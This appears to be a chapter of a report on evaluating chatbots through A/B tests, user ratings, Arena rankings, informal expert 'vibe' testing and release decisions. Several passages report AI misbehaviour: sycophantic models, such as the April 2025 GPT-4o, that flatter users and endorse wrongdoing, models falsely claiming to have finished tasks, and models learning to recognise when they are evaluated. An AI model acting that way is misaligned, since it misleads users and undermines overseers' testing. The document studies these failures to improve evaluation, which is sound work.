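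The finished work also doesn't show much of what a model is like to use. A maintainer reading a code change can't tell whether the model asked sensible questions or argued about every correction. Kan and colleagues say that OpenAI's newest models are extremely unpleasant to work with, and they attribute GPT-6.2 Astra's poor reputation on social media to this, even though it leads their benchmark. How a model behaves in conversation matters a great deal to someone who talks to it all day, though it may not matter much for a task that runs unattended overnight. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 would have been hard to detect in a spreadsheet or a software repair. To measure this behavior, a company has to observe conversations or ask users about them.

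## A/B tests, ratings and votes from users

A company that runs a chatbot can learn how people respond to a new version from its existing users, without recruiting testers. Users return or stay away, rate replies thumbs up or down, or choose between two replies. They bring their own problems and judge by their own standards, so this evidence seems closer to measuring usefulness than results on any benchmark task. The most careful way to collect it is an A/B test.

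### What an A/B test estimates

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model makes people more likely to return the next day. Each user would behave one way with the old model and perhaps another way with the new one, but the company can see only one of the two. Comparing this week's users with last week's is unreliable, because the school holidays may have started. Volunteers are no better, since people who volunteer to try a new model are probably keener on chatbots. If a computer assigns users at random, however, the two groups will on average be alike in every other respect, including patience, loneliness and anything else that nobody recorded. The company can then calculate

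effect = average result with the new model − average result with the old model

and attribute any difference beyond chance to the model.

Suppose each group has 10,000 users, and 50% of those with the old model and 51.5% of those with the new model return. The standard error of the difference is about 0.7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.9 points, and the new model probably brings more people back. The company would need nine times as many users to detect a half-point effect as clearly.

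Effects are often that small, because two versions may behave differently only some of the time. If they differ in a tenth of conversations, a 5-point effect in those conversations becomes half a point overall. The travel site Booking.com deals with this by comparing customers only in situations where its old and new models disagree. That is harder with a chatbot, because its replies nearly always differ in wording, even when the difference doesn't matter.

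The result is also an average for one measure over the length of the trial, so a model that helps experienced programmers but confuses beginners could show no effect.

### Booking.com's offline gains

In 2019 Booking.com researchers Lucas Bernardi, Themis Mavridis and Pablo Estevez published lessons from about 150 models, including ones that predict how flexible a traveller is about the destination. They compared each new model's offline gain over the old one with its effect on a business measure in a live experiment. The correlation was −0.1, according to Data Science Central, so the size of the offline gain was practically no guide to the commercial gain.

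Such a correlation is imprecise unless it is based on a great many pairs of models. With 25 pairs, for example, a result of −0.1 would be consistent with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.3, though a strong positive relationship would still be unlikely.

*150 successful machine learning models*, Colyer's (2019) summary of the paper, gives four possible explanations. There may be no more business to win, or the two models may agree so often that few customers see any difference. A model may also have become very good at attracting clicks that don't lead to bookings. Finally, its predictions may have become accurate enough to unsettle people, an effect called the "uncanny valley".

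Booking.com's machine learning projects still tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects, but offline scores couldn't show which further improvement would pay off. Predicting travellers' preferences is a much narrower job than a chatbot's, so the −0.1 correlation may not hold for chatbots. However, at least two of the explanations for it could easily apply to a chatbot that already answers most questions well.

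Booking.com can count bookings, but a chatbot company has no equally clear sign that a conversation was useful, so it has to rely on measures closer to Booking.com's clicks.

### What a thumbs-up records

The café owner can click thumbs-up on a review of her business plan before she has been to the bank. If the bank later refuses the loan, she is unlikely to go back and change her rating, and OpenAI may never find out about the refusal. Booking.com also has to wait to check some of its predictions, such as whether a guest will leave a review, but it finds out after the trip.

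The ratings also come only from users who choose to click. Suppose 800 users are pleased with a model and 200 are annoyed, and that 2% of the pleased users and 5% of the annoyed ones click. The model gets 16 thumbs up and 10 down, or 62% approval. If a warmer manner gets 4% of the pleased users to click, approval rises to 76%, although no more users are pleased than before. Side-by-side choices avoid some of this problem because everyone who answers compares the same two replies, but they still record a preference formed within a minute or so.

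Jessica, writing about the GPT-4o update, worried that people are poor judges of what is good for them, and that companies need a model pleasant enough to keep users coming back. Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon have since tested both concerns.

### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models side with the user. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these writers were, but the models affirmed what the writer had done in 51% of cases, on average. The Decoder gives the example of someone who hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top human reply was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take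 their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own in an eight-turn chat with a model set up either to take their side or to disagree.

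Participants rated the replies that took their side as 9% to 15% better in quality. They also trusted that model more and said they were about 13% more likely to return to it for similar questions. But after the live chat, those who had received approving replies judged themselves more in the right than the other group did, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends, by 0.49 points. These differences were larger in the imagined quarrels, at up to 2.04 and 1.45 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, about 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

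A company that A/B tested these two chatbots would therefore have seen higher ratings, and probably more return visits, for the one that left people less willing to apologise. OpenAI's trial users had also preferred the flattering GPT-4o, but many things changed at once in that case, whereas the researchers here varied the flattery deliberately.

The experiments are stronger evidence about ratings than about harm. Every participant got either approval or disapproval, with no neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the benefits of criticism rather than harm from approval, and some of the lower ratings may reflect a dislike of being told off. Nobody checked who was right in the real quarrels. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous ones, according to an earlier version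 of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so some participants who felt more in the right may have been right. The imagined quarrels don't have this problem because the forum had already judged them.

The evidence for "dependence" is even weaker, because it is based on what people said after one exchange about whether they would return. The researchers did not check whether they did.

Better survey questions might not solve the problem. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so a company that asked users whether a reply was honest could get the wrong answer. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

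### How public votes become a ranking

Companies also watch the public votes on Arena. Simply counting wins would be unfair, since some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses a method called the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a rating R and assumes that

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. It can compare two models that were never matched directly, as long as a chain of other matches connects them. The method assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A will tend to beat C.

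Differences at the top of the ranking are small. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology site, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late November with 1527 points and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1503. By the rating formula, Gemini would win about 53 of every 100 votes between the two, ignoring ties. A buyer could easily prefer the seventh model, especially since it was among the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

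Voters also respond to how an answer looks. In 2024 the site's operators wondered why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low, when people's experience suggested otherwise. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported that the ranking changed once they controlled for length and formatting by giving style its own rating, as if it were another competitor. Arena measures the length of each answer and counts its headings, bold passages and lists. A model that leads by 15 points would fall behind after the adjustment if its longer answers were worth 20 points.

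Whether a ranking should adjust for formatting depends on what the buyer wants to know. Headings can make a long answer easier to use, so removing their effect may remove part of the model's usefulness. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that also controls for loading time. This compares the answers more fairly, but people who use the slower model still have to wait.

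### Llama 4 and private testing

In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model Llama 4 Maverick had an Arena score of 1417, which it credited to "an experimental chat version" in the announcement reproduced by Willison. That version ranked second, or fifth with the adjustment for style, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Arena's operators then said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version "to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that the version Meta released to the public came 32nd when Arena tested it.

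The style adjustment moved the experimental version down only three places, so length and formatting probably explain little of the gap between second and 32nd, and voters must have liked something else about it. Arena later extended the adjustment to emojis and positive tone, as *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, describes. Arena cautions that this analysis is observational, so cheerful answers may have won votes because they were also better.

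Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million Arena matches in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. A developer could test many variants this way and publish only the best score, and part of its lead would probably be due to luck.

To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the difference was ordinary noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points and the margins overlapped. But a developer who is allowed to pick the higher score still benefits from that noise.

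The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues estimated from a simulation that testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points. Arena had objected to an earlier figure of 100, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, simulated identical submissions. A rough calculation for that case supports Arena. After n votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error of a score is about

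SE = (400 / ln 10) / √(n / 4)

which is 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The best of 50 identical copies would then score about 14 points too high.

Real variants differ, however, and the researchers' simulation allowed for this. When they entered two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Arena replies that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This defence is reasonable if voters prefer the model that helps them most, but if they prefer the one that flatters them, testing 27 variants is an efficient way to find the most flattering.

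Private testing also gives developers data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena. When they raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters.

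Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. Arena now sells evaluations to AI developers and had annualized revenue of $100 million in June, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test multiple variants privately, and Arena reports those results only to the developer. But it marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. A developer who wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ.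 An April version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also said that developers could choose a system prompt for their public models, but the current rules omit that sentence.

These rules should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode, and the fresh votes remove the advantage of a lucky score. They don't help when a model wins by suiting voters' tastes, because new voters will probably share those tastes.

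### Faults that a short trial catches or rewards

A trial of a week or two is good at finding faults that annoy people immediately. If a new version crashes, users leave, and the company can see this within hours. Users also react to slowness. When Booking.com deliberately made its pages about 30% slower, it lost about 0.5% of its conversions, according to Colyer, though measuring so small a loss takes a large experiment. If people find a model curt or preachy, they can click thumbs-down or choose the other reply.

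Users are much less likely to report a confident mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot about business loans usually doesn't know the answer, so a wrong reply that is clear and complete may look better to her than a hesitant correct one. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluations favoured answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities made language models better judges but did not significantly improve crowdsourced judgements.

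In October, Arena added a ranking that looks directly for some of these faults. It considers whether a model takes actions nobody asked for, attributes statements to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task. Votes can miss the last of these, because a user who believes the claim has good reason to vote for the model.

Flattery and dependence are worse problems, because a short trial may count them as successes. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the flattering model got better ratings. A chatbot's usage figures rise when someone consults it before every message to her sister. If she instead solves her problem in one conversation and closes the app, she may look like a lost customer.

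One remedy is to ask users for written comments as well as ratings or votes. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI planned an optional "alpha" phase for some releases, in which interested users could comment before launch. Volunteers are not a random sample, but they can describe specific problems, such as a model praising everything.

A company could also keep a random group of users on the old version for several months, then ask both groups whether the advice they followed had worked. That would come much closer to measuring usefulness, but OpenAI updated GPT-4o so often that a new version could easily have replaced the one being tested before the answers came in.

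## Studies of informal expert testing

An A/B test can cover thousands of conversations, but it mostly records which version users preferred. An expert tester has far fewer conversations with a model but can sometimes explain what is wrong with it. Researchers have only recently begun to study how people do this testing and how far to trust the results.

### Who tests, and how

Experienced model designers at OpenAI do a vibe check, which the company calls "a kind of human sanity check". They ask whether the model's responses feel helpful and respectful, and whether it behaves according to the values in the Model Spec. Lambert considers OpenAI's whole set of checks standard practice, and describes the informal part as vibe tests and a review of particular prompts for odd behaviour.

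AI companies also let selected outsiders try a model before launch. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* describes how customers tested Claude Opus 4.6. The software company Lovable used design benchmarks, complex tasks and vibe checks. An engineer at Shopify had the model translate a large code library from one programming language to another, and said he had no substantial feedback to give. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, so these accounts are better evidence of how companies test than of how good the model was.

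Independent reviewers mostly test models on their own work. *GPT-6 Astra Review* (Vo, 2026) describes a list of tasks and side projects that Vo had given to every model for six months. Earlier models had all got stuck on them. Writers at Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra before its launch. Among other jobs, they had it redesign a personal website and train a program to play a strategy board game.

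Less famous product teams work in a similar way. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people in early 2025 who mostly build products on other companies' language models, such as a system that writes up clinical conversations. Twelve began with vibe checks, and one called them irreplaceable, but only three could explain at all clearly what they did.

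One of the three interviewees was building a creative writing assistant. She gave the model nearly the same prompt for different characters, judged whether each reply sounded like a real person speaking, and recorded a mark for it in a huge spreadsheet. Another, who worked on an educational platform, listed what he liked and disliked in the model's output and turned the list into criteria for judging later output. The third found his checks harder to describe, but he used them to decide what to look for. He then generated many more replies with different models and settings and asked users to rate them.

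Some teams found faults but couldn't fix them, because they couldn't tell whether the faults came from the prompt, the documents supplied to the model or the model itself. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap. A laboratory faces a similar problem when an update combines many changes, as the GPT-4o update did.

The researchers argue that informal checks are necessary because the systems are unpredictable, and that teams will still need them when better metrics arrive. The interviews show why people rely on these checks, since one participant called standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for his product. But nobody compared the participants' impressions with how their products later performed, so the interviews can't establish how well the checks work.

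### A survey and 40 public comparisons

Itzhak and colleagues asked their 51 mostly technical volunteers about vibe-testing and how they judge a model's output. Of those who answered, 82% had vibe-tested a model. Nearly three-quarters typically tried tasks from their own work, and 65% compared different models' outputs. Almost half checked tone or personality, and 45% gave deliberately vague instructions to see what the model would do.

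Only 10% of the testers had a consistent set of prompts, while 51% improvised. A tester who improvises can't easily tell whether this month's model is worse than last month's or was just asked harder questions.

Of the volunteers, 86% had used a model that felt significantly better or worse than its scores suggested. When asked what benchmarks fail to measure well, 61% chose fit with their own workflow, and 41% chose style, tone or personality. The 86% figure is easy to overstate, because nearly all the volunteers used AI tools every day and a single surprising model would have been enough for a "yes". The researchers also asked how closely people's impressions matched published scores, on a scale from 1 to 7. Half chose 5 or 6, and fewer than a quarter chose 3 or lower. These users seem to think that benchmarks are usually roughly right but occasionally badly wrong.

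Even that agreement may be somewhat inflated, since about 90% of the volunteers knew the published scores at least to some extent. Someone who has just read that a model set a record may be more likely to find it clever. The participants had also volunteered for a study of informal testing, which probably attracted people who already did it.

To see how people test models in practice, Itzhak and colleagues collected 40 public comparisons. Half were YouTube reviews, and the rest were Reddit threads, blog posts and news articles. Each had to name a model, describe at least one concrete test and include a qualitative judgement. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to extract the relevant passages, then checked them. They picked the sources for variety, so the collection shows what kinds of test people invent but not how common each kind is.

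The researchers used these comparisons and the survey to define vibe-testing in two parts, what people ask and how they judge the answer. They list seven ways the question can vary, including how difficult the task is, how much the tester leaves unsaid, and who the answer is for. The café owner might paste in her own plan, leave out the rent to see whether the model asks about it, and judge the reply by whether a loan officer would read it. An accountant could test with the same plan, judge the reply by its treatment of tax, and have equally good reason to prefer a different model.

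### When personalised prompts change the winner

Itzhak and colleagues then built a program that imitates this process and tried it on short programming problems, 100 each from extended versions of MBPP and HumanEval. They described four users, ranging from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had a language model rewrite each problem as that user might ask it. One original problem was to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. In the rewritten versions, the beginner asks for simple code to paste into a notebook, with an explanation before each block, while the advanced developer asks for finished code and a very brief note on how it works.

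Pairs of models answered the original and rewritten prompts. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won. If both or neither passed, other language models judged which answer suited the user better. As a control, the researchers reworded the problems without adding anything about the user. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 won on the MBPP problems against GPT-4o and against GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI.

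| User and opponent | Original prompt | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, against GPT-4o | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| Advanced developer, against GPT-4o | 88% | 95% | 82% |
| Beginner, against GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Advanced developer, against GPT-OSS-20B | 91% | 93% | 58% |

For the beginner, personalising the prompt reversed the result against both opponents, while neutral rewording changed almost nothing. A benchmark that only counted correct programs would have shown little difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, because with the original prompts both solved the problem in about nine out of ten comparisons. Personalisation also helped Gemini 3 Pro against a much smaller Google model, but it made less difference between two Qwen models.

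The researchers noticed that GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer answers like a tutor's. The original prompt did not mention that the answer was for a beginner, although the judges had that information. The personalised prompt did mention it, and GPT-5.1 adapted. The experiment therefore partly measures how well each model follows instructions about its reader, and a real beginner may not write such detailed instructions. When the researchers added just one to three words, such as "simple", GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-OSS-20B rose only from 3% to 16%.

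The size of the effect also depended on which models rewrote the prompts and judged the answers. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 rewrote the prompts, competed and was one of the judges. In another version, Qwen3-32B rewrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 did not judge. GPT-5.1 then won 40% of the beginner's comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B, up from 4% with the original prompts but short of the majority it won in the main experiment. GPT-OSS-20B was one of the two remaining judges, so this version may instead have been biased in that model's favor.

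Six graduate students checked a small sample of the judgements. On the original prompts, they agreed with one another 94% of the time and with the language models about 89% of the time. On the personalised prompts, these figures fell to 40% and 50%. The sample included only eight personalised comparisons, and the students found the task exhausting and sometimes skimmed the long answers. Itzhak and colleagues call this part of the check inconclusive. The reversals therefore remain uncertain, because people did not confirm the judgements that produced them.

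The experiment is still a good reason to test a model with prompts like the ones its intended users would write. It can't show how well experts judge models, since no expert testers took part.

### How VibeCheck finds differences in style

A tester may feel that two models differ but struggle to say how. In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) built a program to put such differences into words and measure them. They define a "vibe" as an axis along which two texts can perceptibly differ, such as from formal to friendly.

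The program starts by giving GPT-4o small batches of prompts, each with two models' answers, and asking it to list the differences. It merges the lists into a set of common axes. Two other language models then decide, for each pair of answers, which one is further along each axis. They judge every pair in both orders, and a judge whose choice depends on the order counts as seeing no difference. For each axis, the program calculates

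separability = (pairs in which model A is further along − pairs in which model B is) / all pairs

If A is friendlier in 50 of 100 pairs, B is friendlier in 20 and the other 30 are tied, the separability is 0.3. The program drops any axis that has a separability too close to zero or that the judges rarely agree about. It uses the remaining axes to predict which model wrote each answer and which answer the user preferred. It then returns to the pairs where it misidentified the models and looks for differences it missed.

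Dunlap and colleagues used VibeCheck to study why Llama 3 70B was about as popular on Arena in 2024 as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although it scored lower on benchmarks such as MMLU. VibeCheck found that Llama was friendlier and funnier, used more examples and more bold or italic text, and commented less on ethics. Voters tended to like these traits. The traits identified which model wrote an answer 80% of the time but predicted the voter's preference only 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A fixed list of ten common differences predicted preferences about equally well. VibeCheck's search for traits was therefore more useful for telling the models apart than for explaining people's choices.

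Another comparison used only maths problems that both GPT-4o and the largest Llama model had solved. A benchmark would score the two sets of answers identically, but language-model judges preferred GPT-4o's answers 76% of the time. VibeCheck found that Llama used more headings and over-explained its steps. The models tested have since been replaced, but the method would work on newer ones.

The researchers also compared VibeCheck's findings with those of 200 annotators, who had described the differences between ChatGPT's answers and human ones in an earlier study. VibeCheck found most of the same differences but missed that ChatGPT sometimes made up facts. Dunlap and colleagues blame the model that proposed the axes. Made-up facts are also harder to find, because they can look real until someone checks them. VibeCheck's judges are often wrong too, and it can find different axes each time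 it runs. It also can't show whether people liked an answer for its friendliness or for something that came with it, such as accuracy.

A company could run a program such as VibeCheck on the old and new versions of its chatbot, and the program might describe a change that testers notice but can't name. The company would still have to decide whether the change was good. VibeCheck treats a trait as more useful if it predicts what users prefer, but users can prefer a change for the worse, as OpenAI's trial users did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Dunlap's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *So What's the Vibe?*, presents this kind of work as part of a cycle in which developers train a model, evaluate it, identify its failures and improve it.

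### What a tester can detect

How likely a tester is to see a fault depends mostly on how often it occurs. If a fault appears in a proportion p of conversations, and a team of testers has n conversations like those of ordinary users, then

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| The fault appears in | 20 conversations | 200 conversations | 2,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
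| 1 in 100 | 18% | 87% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

At ten minutes each, 200 conversations take more than 33 hours. Testers who hold that many have a good chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100 conversations, but would probably miss one that occurs once in 1,000. If they see no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

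A rare fault can affect many people. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 had only one conversation a week, a fault that appeared in one in 1,000 conversations would have affected half a million conversations a week. A company needs automated searches to find faults this rare. Replaying past conversations has helped OpenAI uncover some new kinds of misbehaviour before release.

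The formula assumes that testers choose their conversations at random, but experts can do better by looking where they expect trouble. Suppose a fault appears only in conversations about personal crises, which make up a twentieth of all conversations, and that it appears in a fifth of those. Its overall rate is 1 in 100. A tester who has ten conversations about personal crises has an 89% chance of seeing it, slightly higher than with 200 random conversations. But a tester who asks only about code and business plans will never see it. Much of a tester's skill is probably in knowing what to try, which is also why testers with similar interests can all miss the same fault.

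Testers can find a change in tone like GPT-4o's much more easily, because it appears in nearly every conversation. But they must remember what the old version was like, or have it open beside the new one, because a single warm reply doesn't show that the model has become warmer.

Suppose the old version flattered people in 20% of conversations and the new one does so in 60%. In 20 conversations with each version, a tester would expect to see flattery about four times from the old one and 12 times from the new one, which is hard to overlook. But if the rate rose only from 20% to 25%, the tester would need about 1,100 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Testers are therefore likely to notice a sudden change but miss a gradual one, so a model could become much more flattering over several updates without any one of them feeling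 wrong.

Testers also have to recognise a fault when it appears. If they do so only 30% of the time, they will notice a fault that occurs in 1 in 100 conversations in only 0.3% of conversations. Their chance of catching it in 200 conversations then drops from 87% to 45%.

Testers may notice something about a model without being able to name it. OpenAI's testers noticed the new GPT-4o's tone but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Ethan Mollick's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, published in One Useful Thing, says that differences between models are "hard to describe, but are easily recognizable". The tester who turned his likes and dislikes into a list of criteria asked himself what exactly he disliked about a reply, which gave him something specific to check in the next one.

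### What can mislead a tester

Testers usually know which version is new, and may know that it scored well. Arena hides the models' names from voters, and the graduate students who checked the personalised prompts didn't know which models they were judging. OpenAI's account of its vibe checks doesn't mention a similar precaution. Little direct evidence shows how much knowing a model's identity changes an expert's verdict. But expectations can persist despite experience, as they did for the programmers in METR's trial who still thought AI had made them faster.

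A company could easily reduce the problem by hiding the labels. A tester who thinks the new version is more flattering could read ten pairs of replies, in random order, and try to pick the new version's reply in each. Someone guessing would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time. A high score would confirm that the tester had noticed a real difference, though the company would still have to decide whether it mattered to users.

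Testers may also want different things from users. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports that GPT-5 had strong benchmark scores and praise from early testers when it came out in August 2025, but users quickly complained that it struggled with basic tasks. Before the GPT-4o update, testers had been more worried than the scores suggested, but this time they agreed with the scores and many users were still unhappy. Some were upset that they could no longer choose older models such as GPT-4o, a loss that testers have no reason to consider if they are asked only whether the new model is good.

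The early testers may also have used a different model from the one released. Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson* describes how Theo, a YouTuber, praised GPT-5 after OpenAI invited him to test it. When viewers accused him of being a shill, he said the released model was not the one he had tested. He had an obvious reason to defend himself, but his explanation is plausible. Anthropic's staff missed a bug in Claude Code partly because their version differed from their customers'. In both cases, the testers may have judged their own version correctly.

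Experts can misjudge what counts as a fault. One researcher told van der Maden and colleagues about sessions in which people thought aloud while trying a voice system. When the model did something only loosely related to the request, the technical staff saw a bug, but the user was delighted.

Testing a model only briefly causes other mistakes. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* repeats its earlier warning that the worst day to review a model is the day it comes out, because reviewers don't yet know enough about it. Some faults take time to appear, such as a bug in sessions left idle for an hour. A reviewer may also start with unusually hard tasks and only later learn how the model handles ordinary ones. Claude Fable 5.2 came out with a record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A week later, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommended it for difficult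 or very long tasks, but he thought it no better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes and found it worse for editing his own writing.

Experienced reviewers also disagree. Latent Space judged GPT-6 Astra fully capable of doing an AI engineer's work. Katie Parrott, reporting on tests by the staff of the newsletter company Every, wrote that they would try Astra for writing, consulting and visual prototypes but keep using Claude Fable 5.1 for a complicated product. Both verdicts may be right for the work each group does. A company that averaged them would get a lukewarm score and lose the useful information about what kind of work each group had in mind. But if two testers disagree about whether the same reply is flattering, at least one of them is probably a poor judge of flattery.

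Finally, testers depend on the companies whose models they test. The Latent Space writers were doing similar work with other companies' models, but said they wrote about Astra because OpenAI had given them the most generous trial limits. The limits therefore affected which model readers heard about, though this doesn't show that they made the writers' verdict more favorable. Customer testimonials are even weaker evidence, and Mowshowitz thinks the ones for Fable 5.2 were written by AI.

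Staff testers face pressure from colleagues who want to release the product. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people, ten of whom described having to argue for evaluation within their organisations. One said that evaluators without a systematic approach end up telling their colleagues to rebuild a finished product.

Outside safety testers have similar trouble getting enough time and access. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), they often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit, so they can't test thoroughly before release. A former METR researcher also told Axios that models are learning to recognise when someone is evaluating them. An improvised conversation may look less like a test than a standard question does, but a usage limit would hurt informal testing too. If the limit cut the number of conversations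 from 200 to 50, the chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1 in 100 conversations would fall from 87% to 39%.

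## Deciding on a release when testers and numbers disagree

OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 despite some testers' unease. How much weight such unease deserves depends on how often uneasy testers are right, and on how much more harm a bad launch does than a needless delay. OpenAI's account includes neither figure, so the numbers in the following example are illustrative.

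### What the testers' unease is worth

Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault that the company's tests don't measure. Testers voice unease about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. Among 2,000 updates, 100 would be faulty, and the testers would be uneasy about 60 of those and about 285 of the 1,900 sound ones. Therefore

chance of a fault after unease = 60 / (60 + 285) ≈ 17%

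If the testers had no complaint, the chance would be 40 / (40 + 1,615), or about 2.4%.

Holding the update back causes a delay whether or not the update has a fault. Suppose a bad launch does as much harm as ten delays. If p is the chance of a fault, the expected harm from launching equals that of 10p delays, so holding is better whenever p is above 10%. At 17% the company should hold the update, although about five times out of six it will be delaying a sound one. A manager therefore shouldn't require testers to show that an update is probably bad before agreeing to hold it.

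Good scores lower the 17% chance of a fault only if the fault would have made the scores worse. If 90% of updates pass the company's tests whether or not they have the fault, 17% of those that pass are still faulty. If only 30% of faulty updates pass, while 90% of the others still do, the chance of a fault falls to 18 / (18 + 256.5), or about 7%, and the company should launch. High maths scores were therefore not evidence against the testers' doubts about GPT-4o's manner.

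A good A/B test result can even raise the probability that an update has a fault. Suppose the hidden fault is always flattery, and that 80% of flattering updates win with users, compared with half of the sound ones. If testers were uneasy about an update, a win with users then raises the chance of a fault from about 17% to 48 / (48 + 142.5), or about 25%.

Other numbers favour launching:

| Change to the example | Chance of a fault after unease | Hold if the chance is above | Better choice |
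|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 10% | Hold |
| Testers object to 95% of faulty updates and 90% of sound ones | 5% | 10% | Launch |
| Only 1% of updates have such a fault | 4% | 10% | Launch |
| A bad launch costs three times a delay | 17% | 33% | Launch |

Testers who object to nearly everything catch nearly every fault, but an objection from them is almost no evidence that a fault exists. A company can limit the damage from a bad launch by starting with 1% of users and making the release easy to reverse, so it can reasonably take more risk with that release.

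The number of testers who object also matters. If two testers judge independently, each with the original error rates, the chance of a fault is about 46% when both object but 9% when only one does. Their judgments aren't independent if they have already discussed the model, so the company should record each tester's opinion before they talk.

A manager can also spend a few days finding out what is bothering the testers. Suppose this costs a fifth of a full delay, reveals 80% of real faults and never condemns a sound update. The expected cost is

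0.2 + 0.174 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10) ≈ 0.69 delays

compared with 1 for holding the update and 1.74 for launching it at once. A short investigation is the best of the three choices, provided that somebody knows how to investigate a feeling.

### From a feeling to a test

Testers can start by collecting the conversations that bothered them. Someone then has to describe the behaviour precisely enough for another person to recognise it, such as "praises a business plan without mentioning its obvious flaw" rather than "slightly off". They can then write test cases, perhaps 50 business plans with a serious flaw and 50 good ones. The good plans are there so that a model can't get full marks by criticising everything.

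Engineers then run the cases on both the old and the new version. If the old version praises 10 of the flawed plans and the new one praises 30, the testers were right, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two versions do equally well, either the testers were reacting to something else or the old version already had the fault. If a test separates good versions from bad ones, engineers add it to the permanent suite and run it on every later update.

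The behaviour is hard to name precisely because "sycophancy" covers several things. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures three of them. In a test called SycEval, the model answers a question and then faces increasingly forceful rebuttals, from a simple contradiction to one with a citation. The main measure is how often it abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. A second test gives the model a user's views on philosophy, politics or language technology and checks whether its answer agrees with them. The third, ELEPHANT, tests social sycophancy, which is closer to what GPT-4o did. A model could keep its correct answers under rebuttal and still tell a user that a bad business idea, such as a soggy cereal café, has potential.

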